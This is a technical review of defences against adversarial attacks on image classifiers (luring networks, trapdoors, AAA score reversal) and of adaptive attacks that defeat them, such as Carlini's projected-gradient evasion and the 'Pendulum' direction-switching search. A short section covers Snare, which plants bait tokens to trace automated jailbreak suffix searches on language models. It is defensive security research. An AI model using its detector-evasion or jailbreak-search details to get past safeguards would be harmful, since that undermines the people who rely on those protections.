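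The type of image matters even more. At the same attack budget of 0.03, close to the common 8/255, M keeps 81% accuracy on SVHN but only 30% on CIFAR-10. The table's better result for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10 doesn't show that luring works better on ImageNet, because the attacker there has only about half the budget.

The weaker result on CIFAR-10 may come partly from the lower training weight λ there, which puts less pressure on T to differ from M. On ImageNet, another possible difficulty is that the luring loss pushes down only one class, M's second choice, while dozens of the 1,000 categories may be nearly as close, such as similar breeds of dog. If luring works mainly by changing the ranking, the attacker can still push an image towards many of these other classes in ways that also fool M. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

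The CIFAR-10 baseline, Stack, is simply P and M retrained together, yet attacks on it still left the original M with 24% accuracy. Each test used 1,000 pictures, so the standard error of the six-point difference is about two points. The choice of pictures probably doesn't explain the difference, but a second training run of P could change it.

Stack also has an advantage that AC_M doesn't measure. The luring network includes an exact copy of the target, M, but Stack doesn't, because retraining changes M's parameters. On CIFAR-10, a defender who ships the luring network on devices gains six points against transfer but exposes M's parameters to anyone who can open the device.

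All three baselines start from M, so the comparison omits an obvious alternative, a public model trained separately. Hong and colleagues call this a "trivial and uninteresting, but perfect solution" to the problem of publishing a model safely, since an attacker could have trained such a model without the company's help. It requires a second training pipeline, and the small model may be less accurate.

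Their measure of transfer is the relative fooling rate, the accuracy M loses to transferred examples divided by the accuracy it loses to examples made directly on M. For a separately trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.66 with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The luring paper's M kept 30% accuracy, which corresponds to a rate of 0.70 if direct attacks would reduce its accuracy to zero, as they usually do with an undefended model. The two experiments used different models, and MIM-W is a stronger transfer attack than plain PGD, so luring might protect M better in a matched test. The current evidence does not show that luring on CIFAR-10 protects M better than publishing an unrelated model would.

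### False alarms on honest pictures

The DAC counts only attacked pictures, but a system that flags disagreement between T and M also flags any unattacked pictures on which they differ. Bernhard and colleagues do not report how often that happens, though their accuracy figures give a minimum rate.

Let a_M and a_T be the accuracies of M and T on clean test pictures, and let a be the share that both label correctly. M alone is right on a_M − a of the pictures, and T alone on a_T − a. The models must disagree on all of these:

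$$\Pr[M(x) \neq T(x)] \;\ge\; (a_M - a) + (a_T - a)$$

On CIFAR-10, M alone is right on 7.1% of the pictures and T alone on 3.1%, so the system would flag at least 10.2% of unaltered pictures. The minimum is 4.7% for SVHN and 13.8% for ImageNet. The true rate is higher if the models sometimes give different wrong answers for the same picture.

In the first deployment, where there are no flags, users of the public model get less accurate predictions. On CIFAR-10, T is four percentage points less accurate than M (7.1 minus 3.1).

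The flag catches a mistake by M on the 3.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures where only T is right, but the system withholds a correct answer on another 7.1%.

The chance that a flagged picture is an attack depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are attacks. In the settings below, T was wrong on essentially every attacked picture, so the DAC equals the share of attacks that the system would flag.

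| Setting (MIM-W) | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Honest pictures flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ε = 0.08 | 67 | 33 | at least 465 | at most 13% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 55 | 45 | at least 1,366 | at most 4% |
| ImageNet, ε = 6/255 | 33 | 67 | at least 1,366 | at most 2% |

A service could tolerate this if a flag only triggered a quick second check, but it could hardly send every flag to a person or block the account behind it. At CIFAR-10's minimum rate, an honest user who sent 20 pictures would have about an 88% chance of at least one flag.

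### An attacker who knows about the defence

Bernhard and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing by knowing about the luring network, but they did not test this. The argument has some force in the first deployment, because the attacker cannot see M's answers and so cannot tell which perturbations would work on M just from knowing that T is misleading. But the attacker could still use this knowledge in several ways.

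An attacker who knows that the luring loss lowers T's logit for M's second choice can look for a class with an unusually low score, guess that M ranks it second, and craft a perturbation towards it. In the earlier three-class example, T's lowest score belongs to M's second choice. With ten classes this clue would be less reliable, and the perturbation might still fail on M, but the attack takes little effort to try.

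**Training a replacement surrogate.** Luring can make T a poor network for crafting attacks, but it cannot stop an attacker from crafting them on another network. T mostly gives the same top labels as M on ordinary pictures, so an attacker can send it such pictures, ignore its scores, and train a fresh network on the labels. That network learns approximately M's decisions without having P in front of it. Hong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to imitate a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and attacks made on the copy had a relative fooling rate of 0.70, close to the 0.66 for a ResNet-50 trained without imitation. They used the target's full scores, which the luring attacker lacks, but even the model trained without those scores was a useful surrogate.

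**Collecting several versions of T.** A company that updates its devices may release several luring networks for the same M. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem, in which a company replaces its model each time one leaks. The attacker combines all the leaked versions to attack the new one, and a "highly cautious" attacker uses only examples that fool every leaked version. An attacker facing luring networks could likewise keep only the perturbations that fool every released T. If each P misleads in its own way, these perturbations should depend more on M, which all the versions share. Ding and colleagues also say that few if any techniques can produce more than three accurate models with low transfer between them, so a defender can't assume that each new P will mislead in a new direction.

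Bernhard and colleagues assume that nobody extracts M from the public model. But in almost the same setting, Hong and colleagues give the attacker full access to the device model's parameters, reasoning that nothing limits what people can do with a device they own. If that is right, luring suits a public model that runs on the company's own servers much better than one that runs on customers' phones.

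### What accepted answers reveal

Unlike the first deployment, the second reveals information about M's labels to the attacker. The system returns an answer only when T and M agree, so every accepted answer is also M's label. A flag is also informative, at least if the attacker can see both the flag and T's answer. If T labels a picture "dog" and the system flags it, M's label is not "dog".

Bernhard and colleagues accept that M must stay hidden from an attacker who can use label-only attacks. Returning accepted answers breaks that condition. To make a cat picture pass as a dog, an attacker could start a label-only attack from a real dog picture that the system accepts and undo any step that produces a flag or a different answer, so that every step they keep fools both models.

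Even without such a search, an attacker who can see the system's answers can try again. Under MIM-W at ε = 0.08, the luring system on SVHN accepted the same wrong label from both models on 33% of pictures. With that chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would work about 70% of the time. Real attempts on one picture are not independent, so the figure would be lower, but the reported DAC covers only a single attempt.

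The defender could limit queries or block users who trigger many flags, but the false alarms make blocking difficult. The defender could instead always return T's label and silently record disagreements. This keeps M's label hidden, but when an attack on T succeeds, whoever relies on the answer gets the wrong label, and the defender learns of the attack only afterwards.

### Outside evidence

Luring has received little outside scrutiny. Bernhard and colleagues published the method in 2021 at IJCNN, a neural-network conference, and no one seems to have independently replicated it since. They do not seem to have published a successor either. Bernhard finished a doctorate on defences of this kind in December 2021 and now works on computer vision in industry.

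*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a later paper, tests defences more broadly, against an attacker who uses publicly available models as surrogates. The tests covered 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms on three datasets, and the paper's own defence kept 62% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest transfer attack. The main luring results all come from attacks on T or on a baseline built from M. They show whether T is a bad surrogate, but a defender also needs to know what happens when the attacker picks a better one.

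The nearest thing to a second test of the idea is a defence that Hong and colleagues developed for the same setting, apparently independently, since they do not cite the luring paper. They call it similarity-unpairing. Instead of adding a network, they fine-tune the public model f′ so that its input gradients point in different directions from those of the server model f. The simplest version of the loss is

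$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{xe}(f'(x), y) + \lambda\, \cos\!\big(\nabla_x \ell(f'(x), y),\; \nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

averaged over the training data. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps f′ accurate. The second is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Luring works on the order of the logits and hopes that the gradients will follow, while this method acts on the gradients themselves.

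On CIFAR-10, penalising similar gradients with a weight of λ = 1 cut the relative fooling rate under ten-step PGD from 1.00 to 0.09, and the public model kept 91% accuracy. When Hong and colleagues penalised similar logits instead, the rate never fell below 0.61. The luring loss is not the same as a penalty on similar logits, but the comparison suggests that luring might do better with a term for the gradients. The weight needs to be chosen carefully, because the rate was still 1.00 at λ = 0.1, and at λ = 10 it was 0.86 and the public model's accuracy dropped to 72%.

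Hong and colleagues also tried an attack that uses the public model to guide its queries to the server model. Without a guide, the search succeeded on 28% of pictures within 4,000 queries. With an unprotected 8-bit copy as a guide, it succeeded every time, after about 14 queries on average. With the gradient-penalised model as a guide, it succeeded on only 15%, though an attacker who noticed that the guide was hurting could stop using it and recover the 28%.

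Much of the protection disappeared when Hong and colleagues made the public model small enough for a device. After they reduced it to 8-bit numbers and then fine-tuned it, the guided attack succeeded on 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures. On ImageNet it succeeded on 97%, with 240 queries on average, and the relative fooling rate was still 0.91. Longer fine-tuning might help. In these results, as with luring, the protection was much weaker on photographs than the best small-image figures suggest. Hong and colleagues leave open whether stronger attacks could defeat their method.

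## Planting false weaknesses in the model

Shan and colleagues choose in advance where attacks will go by planting trapdoors, which are weaknesses that attacks tend to find first. A defender using a luring network can't choose this, because training rewards T for ranking the classes differently from M, and the defender has to test afterwards which perturbations fail.

Shan and colleagues designed trapdoors for an attacker who can see the model's parameters but not its training data or the detector. They ran only a few experiments with black-box attackers, who have less access, and those results are harder to interpret.

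### How to build a trapdoor

The method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which someone poisons a model's training data so that a secret pattern always produces a label of their choice. Here the defender does this to their own model.

1. **Choose a label and a trigger.** The trigger for label y_t is a small patch of random noise, such as a 6 × 6 square in the bottom right corner. The defender blends it faintly into a picture: each pixel value x_i becomes (1 − m_i)x_i + m_iδ_i, where δ_i is the noise and m_i is 0.1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. A value of 100 under noise of 250 becomes 115.
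2. **Train the model to link them.** The defender adds pictures with the trigger to the training set, labels them y_t, and trains on both kinds. With x + Δ for a picture that carries the trigger, the model F minimises

$$\ell(F(x), y) + \lambda\, \ell(F(x + \Delta), y_t)$$

3. **Record the signature.** Let g(x) be the list of activations just before the model turns its scores into probabilities. The signature S is the average of g(x + Δ) over many pictures.
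4. **Check every input.** The detector computes the cosine similarity between g(x) and S and flags the input if it exceeds a threshold. For a false positive rate of 5%, the defender sets the threshold at a level that only 5% of honest pictures exceed.

To protect every label, the defender gives each one its own trigger of five small squares scattered over the picture. The detector then compares each input only with the signature of the label the model assigned to it.

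The trigger can change a pixel by up to 25 colour steps, but the PGD attacks in the experiments could change it by only 8, so they could not have copied the trigger in full. Detection therefore depends on weaker perturbations producing a pattern of activations similar to the trigger's.

### What the theorem proves

An attacker who wants the label y_t looks for a small change to a picture that lowers the loss for y_t. Training has made the trigger lower that loss on almost any picture, so the loss should have a deep dip close to each picture, and an attack that follows the gradient should end up there. Shan and colleagues offer two theorems in support of this explanation, but they prove something weaker.

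The first makes two assumptions about an attack A that turns x into A(x):

- The trapdoor works. For any x that the model does not already label y_t, adding the trigger produces y_t with probability at least 1 − μ, where μ is small.
- The attack resembles the trapdoor. The cosine similarity between g(A(x)) and g(x + Δ) is close to 1.

It concludes that the attack also produces y_t with probability at least 1 − μ. This is roughly what one would expect anyway, since the label depends only on the activations, and inputs with nearly the same activations usually get the same label.

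The second theorem allows the attacker's pictures to come from a different distribution than the one the defender used to plant the trapdoor. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most ρ, the attacker's guaranteed success rate falls to 1 − (μ + ρ). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a trigger that works 99% of the time (μ = 0.01), with ρ = 0.05, the attack would succeed at least 94% of the time.

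Both theorems show that attacks resembling the trapdoor succeed. The detector depends on the converse, that successful attacks resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that attackers always follow the trapdoor, and they rely on experiments instead. The gap matters because an attacker needs only one perturbation that fools the model in some other way.

### Detection rates and false alarms

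The experiments are encouraging when attackers don't know about the defence. The table gives the share of attacks detected at a 5% false positive rate, with a trapdoor for every label. The CW attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

| Task | Clean accuracy, without → with trapdoors | PGD | CW | SPSA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.2% → 98.6% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | 94.1% |
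| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.3% → 96.3% | 98.1% | 95.6% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% → 86.9% | 100% | 94.0% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 99.4% → 98.8% | 100% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 94.8% |

The face model has a trapdoor for each of its 1,283 labels, yet it lost less than one point of accuracy. With the threshold set at 2% false positives, the detector caught at least 88% of attacks on every task.

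In the earlier example of a service that receives 100 attacks among 10,000 pictures, the 5% threshold would catch at least 94 attacks and flag 495 honest pictures. About one in six flagged pictures would be an attack. With a 2% threshold, nearly one in three would be. This defender can choose the false alarm rate, unlike a defender who compares T with M.

### Stolen copies and clean surrogates

A black-box attacker has to craft attacks on a surrogate model and transfer them to the target, so the protection depends on whether the surrogate has the trapdoor too. Shan and colleagues trained a surrogate for a traffic-sign model by querying the original with synthetic inputs, many of them close to the boundaries between classes. The surrogate inherited the trapdoor. When they crafted attacks on it and sent them to the original model, the detector caught more than 95% for each of six attack methods,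 at a 5% false positive rate.

Copies may inherit trapdoors less reliably in other settings. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, adapted trapdoors to text classifiers and found that they carried over between a model and its copy only "to some degree", and that on one of four datasets they did not clearly carry over. The attacker's choice of queries should also matter. Ordinary photographs don't contain the trigger, so their labels reveal little about it, and a copy trained only on such labels may not acquire the trapdoor.

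Attacks built using a surrogate model that lacks the trapdoor are hard to detect. Shan and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the trigger, which let the attacker retrain the model until the trigger almost never worked. On traffic signs, the detector caught only 7.4% of the attacks built using this retrained model, barely above its 5% false alarm rate on normal images. The defence still worked because these attacks fooled the trapdoored model only 0% to 6.7% of the time. When the attacker used the original model from before the trapdoor was added, no attack method succeeded more than 3% of the time.

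Shan and colleagues call this result definitive, but Bernhard and colleagues observed the opposite. They used Shan and colleagues' code to train trapdoored versions of their own models. They found that attacks made on the ordinary model M transferred well to the trapdoored one, while attacks made on the trapdoored model transferred poorly to M. They give no figures for transfer from M to the trapdoored model.

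The two findings use different measures of success. Shan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced one chosen wrong label, while Bernhard and colleagues accepted any wrong label, which is much easier to achieve. Such targeted attacks often transfer poorly even between ordinary models, and Shan and colleagues don't report how well theirs transferred without trapdoors. The 3% figure may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task more than the effect of the trapdoors.

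Attacks would transfer from M, the model without the trapdoor, to the trapdoored model but not back if the trapdoored model keeps its natural weaknesses and gains an artificial one. An attack on M exploits a natural weakness that the trapdoored model probably shares, so it can work on both. An attack on the trapdoored model mostly exploits the trapdoor, so it is unlikely to work on M.

If that is right, a trapdoored model is a poor choice for the target when attackers can train a clean surrogate on public data, because their untargeted attacks would often transfer and the detector would miss most of them. The trapdoored model should work better as a decoy, with an ordinary M hidden behind it.

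### Trapdoors and luring as public decoys

Bernhard and colleagues tested that arrangement by crafting attacks on the trapdoored model and sending them to M. They tried several gradient methods and took the result most favourable to the attacker, as they had done for luring. In the table, "M right" is AC_M and "right or flagged" is DAC.

| Dataset | ε | Trapdoor: M right | Luring: M right | Trapdoor: right or flagged | Luring: right or flagged |
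|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 82% | 92% | 97% | 93% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 54% | 69% | 94% | 75% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 27% | 34% | 87% | 45% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 48% | 81% | 58% | 87% |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 38% | 58% | 48% | 71% |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 23% | 48% | 38% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 71% | 58% | 84% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 58% | 30% | 77% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 45% | 16% | 78% | 27% |

Luring works better than trapdoors on SVHN by either measure, and trapdoors work better on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, trapdoors are better for a defender who compares M's output with the decoy's, while luring is better for one who relies on M alone. At ε = 0.4, M is wrong on 73% of the attacks from the trapdoored model but gives the same wrong label as the decoy on only 13%. The perturbations are large enough to confuse M, but they don't push it towards the label the trapdoor was built for.

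At ε = 0.03, the trapdoor figure is 10 points higher on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN, while the luring figure is 51 points lower. Most of the reversal therefore comes from luring's poor performance on CIFAR-10. The lower training weight λ used there probably does not fully explain that performance, because luring was also weak on ImageNet photographs, where Bernhard and colleagues used the full weight of 1.

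Another difference is that T contains M, so T may keep more of M's natural weaknesses than a separate network would. The baselines that put an added network in front of M also did worse on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN at this budget, leaving M with 15% to 24% accuracy compared with 20% to 41%. A trapdoored model, by contrast, has its own parameters. On CIFAR-10, attacks built against it fooled M on 42% of pictures, whereas Hong and colleagues measured a relative fooling rate of 0.66 for an unrelated ordinary model. The models and attacks differ too much for a close comparison, but trapdoors may help beyond the effect of using a separate model. Bernhard and colleagues didn't include an ordinary second model as a baseline, which would have settled whether they do.

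The attacks may also favour one decoy over the other. Some blur the gradient so that a perturbation depends less on the exact position of each pixel. The blur that worked best against luring was 5 or 10 pixels wide on MNIST and SVHN, but only 3 on CIFAR-10. A wide blur could smooth away a trapdoor made of 3 × 3 squares of noise and leave the broader natural weaknesses, which transfer to M. This would fit the table, where M does better behind luring on the two datasets with wide blurs. Separate results for each attack would test this conjecture.

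A trapdoored decoy takes more work to make, since it needs labelled data and a full training run. But if the defender trains it from scratch, someone who extracts its parameters from a device does not obtain M, whereas they would if they extracted a luring network. The scores for comparing outputs also need a false alarm rate, but Bernhard and colleagues don't report how often the trapdoored model disagrees with M on pictures that aren't attacks.

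### Attacks that avoid the trapdoor

After a conference accepted the trapdoor paper, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), he reports breaking the defence's basic version in two and a half hours, including the time to read the code. He also published a recording of the whole session.

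The attack has to fool the classifier and stay below the detector's threshold. Carlini first tried the usual approach of adding the two goals into a single loss, which reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random benign picture, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same kind of loss without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

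A combined loss can waste the perturbation budget by fooling one part far more than necessary while failing on the other. Carlini therefore alternated. While the model still gives the right label, the attack works on the classifier, and once the label is wrong, it works on the detector. To stop one kind of step from undoing the other, the attack removes from the classifier's gradient g_x the part that lies along the detector's gradient g_d:

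$$g = g_x - \frac{g_x \cdot g_d}{\lVert g_d \rVert^2}\, g_d$$

In a two-pixel example with g_x = (3, 1) and g_d = (1, 0), raising pixel 1 would do most to fool the classifier but would also affect the detector. The formula gives (0, 1), so the attack changes only pixel 2. This method reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02, meaning the detector almost always rated clean images as more suspicious than attacks. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught none of the attacks, and the perturbations stayed within the original budget of 8/255.

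Keeping the signature secret did not help, because an attacker can estimate it by crafting many ordinary adversarial examples on the model and averaging their activations. The trapdoor attracts those examples, so their average is close to its signature. The more strongly the trapdoor attracts them, the better the estimate.

Shan and colleagues included both kinds of attack in the final version of their paper: the oracle attack, in which the attacker knows the signature, and the vault attack, in which the attacker estimates it. They accept that both effectively break the basic defence. They then tried a randomised signature, in which the detector checks only a random 5% of the neurons and can switch to a different sample at any time. On MNIST this cut the oracle attack's success rate from nearly 90% to 40%. Planting several trapdoors per label made little difference to the oracle attack, but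 combined with random sampling it brought the vault attack's success rate below 40%.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) defeated the improved defence in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They attacked a version with randomised signatures on CIFAR-10, using a refinement of Carlini's method. At a 5% false positive rate, every targeted attack succeeded, compared with the 2% success rate that Shan and colleagues had first reported. Over 90% still succeeded at a threshold that would reject half of all unmodified images. Shan and colleagues checked the adversarial examples and confirmed that they evaded the detector.

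All these attackers could compute the model's gradients, and Bryniarski and colleagues also gave theirs access to the detector. A black-box attacker can't do this directly but might do something similar with a stolen copy of the model. If the copy has inherited the trapdoor, the attacker can estimate the trapdoor's signature from it, craft perturbations that avoid that signature, and send them to the target. The same method could work against a public decoy, because an attack that avoids the decoy's trapdoor must use a natural weakness, which M may well share. Neither attack seems to have been tried, so the head-to-head figures cover only attackers who use the first weakness they find.

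*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes trapdoors mainly through their original detection results, which hold only for attackers who don't try to avoid the trapdoor.

### Trapdoors in text and language models

Later work has mostly applied trapdoors to data other than images. Le and colleagues defend text classifiers against universal triggers, short phrases that change the predicted label of almost any text. To protect the label "positive" in film reviews, they might add the words "queen gambit" to negative reviews, relabel those reviews as positive, and train the classifier on them. A second network learns to recognise the activations that these words produce in the classifier. It detected up to 99% of attacks made without knowledge of the defence, usually with a false positive rate under 2%.

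Additional trapdoors helped a great deal, unlike in the image experiments. One group of attackers skipped the 20 most effective candidate words at each step of the search, since these might be bait. On one set of film reviews, with BERT as the classifier, detection was only 1.6% with one trapdoor per label but 89% with five. Other attackers built an imitation of the detector and used it to reduce detection to almost zero when each label had one trapdoor, but with ten or more, detection stayed above 98%. Le and colleagues suggest that the search for a universal trigger keeps finding the same few trapdoors wherever it starts, so the attacker never learns about the rest. Attackers with access to the real detector still reduced detection sharply, however many trapdoors there were.

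The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) recommends varied, randomised and regularly updated trapdoors for models that work on graphs. Experience with randomised signatures on images suggests that such measures need testing against attackers who know about them.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, apply the idea to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers it should refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on an automated search for a suffix, a string of tokens added to the request. Du and colleagues choose 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tune the model so that suffixes containing one look more promising during the search, even though the harmful answer remains unlikely. If such a suffix works, its trap tokens reveal the attack.

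Across three models and five attacks, attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average without a defence. With Snare, 8.3% of attempts produced a jailbreak, and 1% did so without being traced. On ordinary text, the tracing rule raised a false alarm on about 0.2% of inputs for two of the models and 5% for the third.

Snare's headline tracing rate of 88%, measured over 124 successful jailbreaks, depends heavily on one attack. That attack was designed to transfer between models and produced 91 of the jailbreaks, all of which Snare traced. Snare traced only 18 of the other 33, or 55%.

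The bait also seems to explain less of the low success rate than the description suggests. When Du and colleagues gave the attacker a list of every trap token to avoid, only 1% of the suffixes contained one, yet none of the attacks worked. The fine-tuning must have made the search harder even when the attacker avoided the trap tokens. They ran this test with only one attack on one model, where it had succeeded 28% of the time without the defence. Another attack would have been a harder test, because on the same model it succeeded 94% of the time without the defence and still got 5% of its attempts past Snare untraced.

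In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use "honeypot" differently, to mean an answer that automated judges often rate as harmful but that would be useless to someone trying to do harm. They use these answers in training rather than as bait, and teach the model to avoid them but to prefer them to answers that would really help an attacker.

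## Reversing the trend in the scores an attacker sees

Luring and trapdoors require the defender to train a network, but Chen and colleagues' defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), needs no training. AAA edits the model's scores just before the service returns them, so that an attacker who follows the greedy rule discards useful changes.

Reversing the trend across the whole margin scale would mislead attackers, but honest users would then see high confidence on the pictures where the model is least confident. AAA instead divides the scale into intervals of width τ and reverses the trend inside each one, so the displayed margin stays within τ of the true one.

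### How AAA computes the false margin

The defender doesn't know the correct label of an incoming picture, so AAA relies on the model's own prediction. The true margin l is the highest logit minus the second highest, which is never negative. AAA first finds the midpoint a of the interval that contains l, which Chen and colleagues call the attractor:

$$a = \Big(\Big\lfloor \frac{l}{\tau} \Big\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\Big)\,\tau$$

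The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With τ = 6, the setting in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, margins between 0 and 6 have the midpoint 3, and margins between 6 and 12 have the midpoint 9. The simplest version of the defence, AAA-linear, then reflects the margin about the midpoint:

$$l_{\text{shown}} = a - \alpha\,(l - a)$$

The parameter α sets how steep the reversed slope is. When α = 1, the reversal is an exact mirror image, and true margins of 5, 4 and 1 appear as 1, 2 and 5.

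Suppose an attacker starts with a picture whose true margin is 5, and the service displays 1. If a candidate lowers the true margin to 4, the service displays 2, so the attacker discards it. A much better candidate, with a true margin of 1, looks even worse because the service displays 5. But if a candidate raises the true margin to 5.5, the service displays 0.5, so the attacker keeps it. The search drifts towards a true margin just under 6, where the displayed margin is close to zero and the attack appears close to succeeding.

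The attack stalls when the true margin is just below 6. A true margin just above 6 belongs to the next interval and is displayed as almost 12, so the attacker won't go higher, and every small step down looks like a failure. The attacker can still succeed with a single change large enough to take the true margin below zero, because the label then changes whatever the scores were.

The defence is weak at the borders between intervals. A true margin of 6.1 is shown as 11.9 and a true margin of 5.9 is shown as 0.1, so a step down across the border looks like a large improvement and the attacker keeps it. A larger τ leaves fewer borders to cross but allows larger errors in the scores.

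### Keeping the confidence usable

Many different sets of logits have the same margin. AAA uses this freedom to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. AAA adjusts the logits z to minimise

$$\big|\,\mathcal{L}_u(z) - l_{\text{shown}}\,\big| + \beta\,\big|\,\sigma(z) - p\,\big|$$

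- 𝓛_u(z) is the margin between the two highest adjusted logits.
- σ(z) is the probability they give to the top class.
- p is a better-calibrated value for that probability. The defender gets it by dividing the original logits by a constant, chosen in advance on a separate set of pictures.
- β weighs calibration against deception. Chen and colleagues use 5.

The optimiser takes 100 steps, but it needs little compute because it works on a short list of logits. On CIFAR-10, the time per picture rose from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds. The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, and clean accuracy did not fall.

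The two terms conflict in the lowest interval. A picture with a true margin of 5.9 should have a confidence near 100%, but its target margin of 0.1 would make the top two classes almost equally likely and keep the confidence below 53%. The optimiser can therefore mislead the attacker more only by giving the user a less accurate confidence. The conflict almost disappears in the higher intervals, because any margin above 6 in a ten-class model means at least 97% confidence. Average calibration can therefore improve even if some pictures in the lowest interval get poor scores.

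### Results against attackers who follow the scores

Chen and colleagues tested AAA-linear against several score-based attacks on two versions of WideResNet, a common image classifier. The table gives the models' accuracy after 2,500 queries per picture, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Attack | How it searches | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, AAA-linear | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, AAA-linear |
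|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| Square | Changes random square patches | 0% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| SignHunter | Estimates the signs of the gradient | 0% | 77% | 14% | 57% |
| SimBA | Tries random directions from a fixed set | 4% | 83% | 21% | 67% |
| NES | Estimates the gradient | 12% | 86% | 65% | 67% |
| Bandits | Estimates the gradient, reusing earlier estimates | 41% | 78% | 66% | 71% |

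The gains are very large on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, NES and Bandits did little damage even without a defence, so their results there provide little evidence about AAA.

Square attack reduced the defended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 81.4% in its first 100 queries, but the next 2,400 lowered it only to 80.6%. This is what one would expect if the search stalls. The attack starts with large patches and shrinks them as it goes, so its early steps have the best chance of jumping out of an interval.

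The attacker's choice of goal or loss made little difference. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, Square attack left the undefended CIFAR-10 model with 3% accuracy and the defended one with 92%. In tests that combined AAA with an adversarially trained model, attackers who followed the cross-entropy loss or the gap between probabilities did about as well as those who followed the margin.

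QueryNet did more damage, reducing the defended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 50% within 100 queries. It trains three surrogate models on the target's outputs and uses them to choose its candidates. An attacker that has another way to choose its search direction evidently depends less on the trend in the scores.

### Searching in the opposite direction

An attacker who suspects AAA-linear can reverse the greedy rule and keep only the candidates that raise the displayed margin. Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries per picture. The accuracy of the defended CIFAR-10 model fell to 57%, compared with 81% under the ordinary attack. Accuracy was 63% when the attack searched in both directions.

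Chen and colleagues argue that such attacks are impractical because an attacker would have to use queries and effort to find out which defence is in place. Reversed search does achieve nothing against an undefended model, but an attacker can try the other direction when the first one fails, without identifying the defence.

Their own answer was a second curve, AAA-sine:

$$l_{\text{shown}} = l - \alpha\,\tau \sin\!\Big(\pi\Big(1 - \frac{2(l-a)}{\tau}\Big)\Big)$$

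Here α is 0.7. The curve has no sudden drops at the borders that would reveal the defence, and it reverses the trend in only part of each interval.

| True margin | Shown by AAA-linear | Shown by AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 |

As the true margin falls from 6 to 0, the displayed margin falls from 6 to about 0.2 at a true margin of 4.3, climbs to about 5.8 at 1.7, and then falls to 0. An attacker who always lowers the displayed margin stalls at a true margin of 4.3, and one who always raises it can get no further than 1.7. In the same 100-query test, AAA-sine kept 78% accuracy against the ordinary attack and over 76% against both adaptive ones.

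### Attackers who switch direction when they stall

Two papers have since found the same way round AAA-sine, apparently independently. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, call it the reverse tactic, and Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, call it the Pendulum attack. The attacker follows a simple routine:

1. Keep candidates that lower the displayed margin.
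2. After a set number of failures in a row, start keeping candidates that raise it.
3. After the same number of failures in a row, switch back, and continue until the label changes or the queries run out.

On the sine curve, the first phase takes the true margin from 6 to 4.3, the second can take it from 4.3 to 1.7, and the third from 1.7 to 0. The attacker doesn't need to know τ or α, or even that the service uses AAA. The second phase can go wrong, because raising the true margin from 4.3 back towards 6 also raises the displayed margin. The attacker can't tell whether the true margin is rising or falling, and may need several more switches to recover.

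Fu and colleagues tested the routine on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, with 2,500 queries each and a budget of ε = 0.05, or about 13 colour steps. They modified Square attack to switch after 23 failures. On RegNet-Y, a convolutional network, accuracy with AAA-linear fell from 79.9% under the ordinary attack to 17.5% under the modified one, and accuracy with AAA-sine fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. On MaxViT-T, the most robust of the three networks they tested, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 40.6% with AAA-linear and from 70.5% to 56.3% with AAA-sine.

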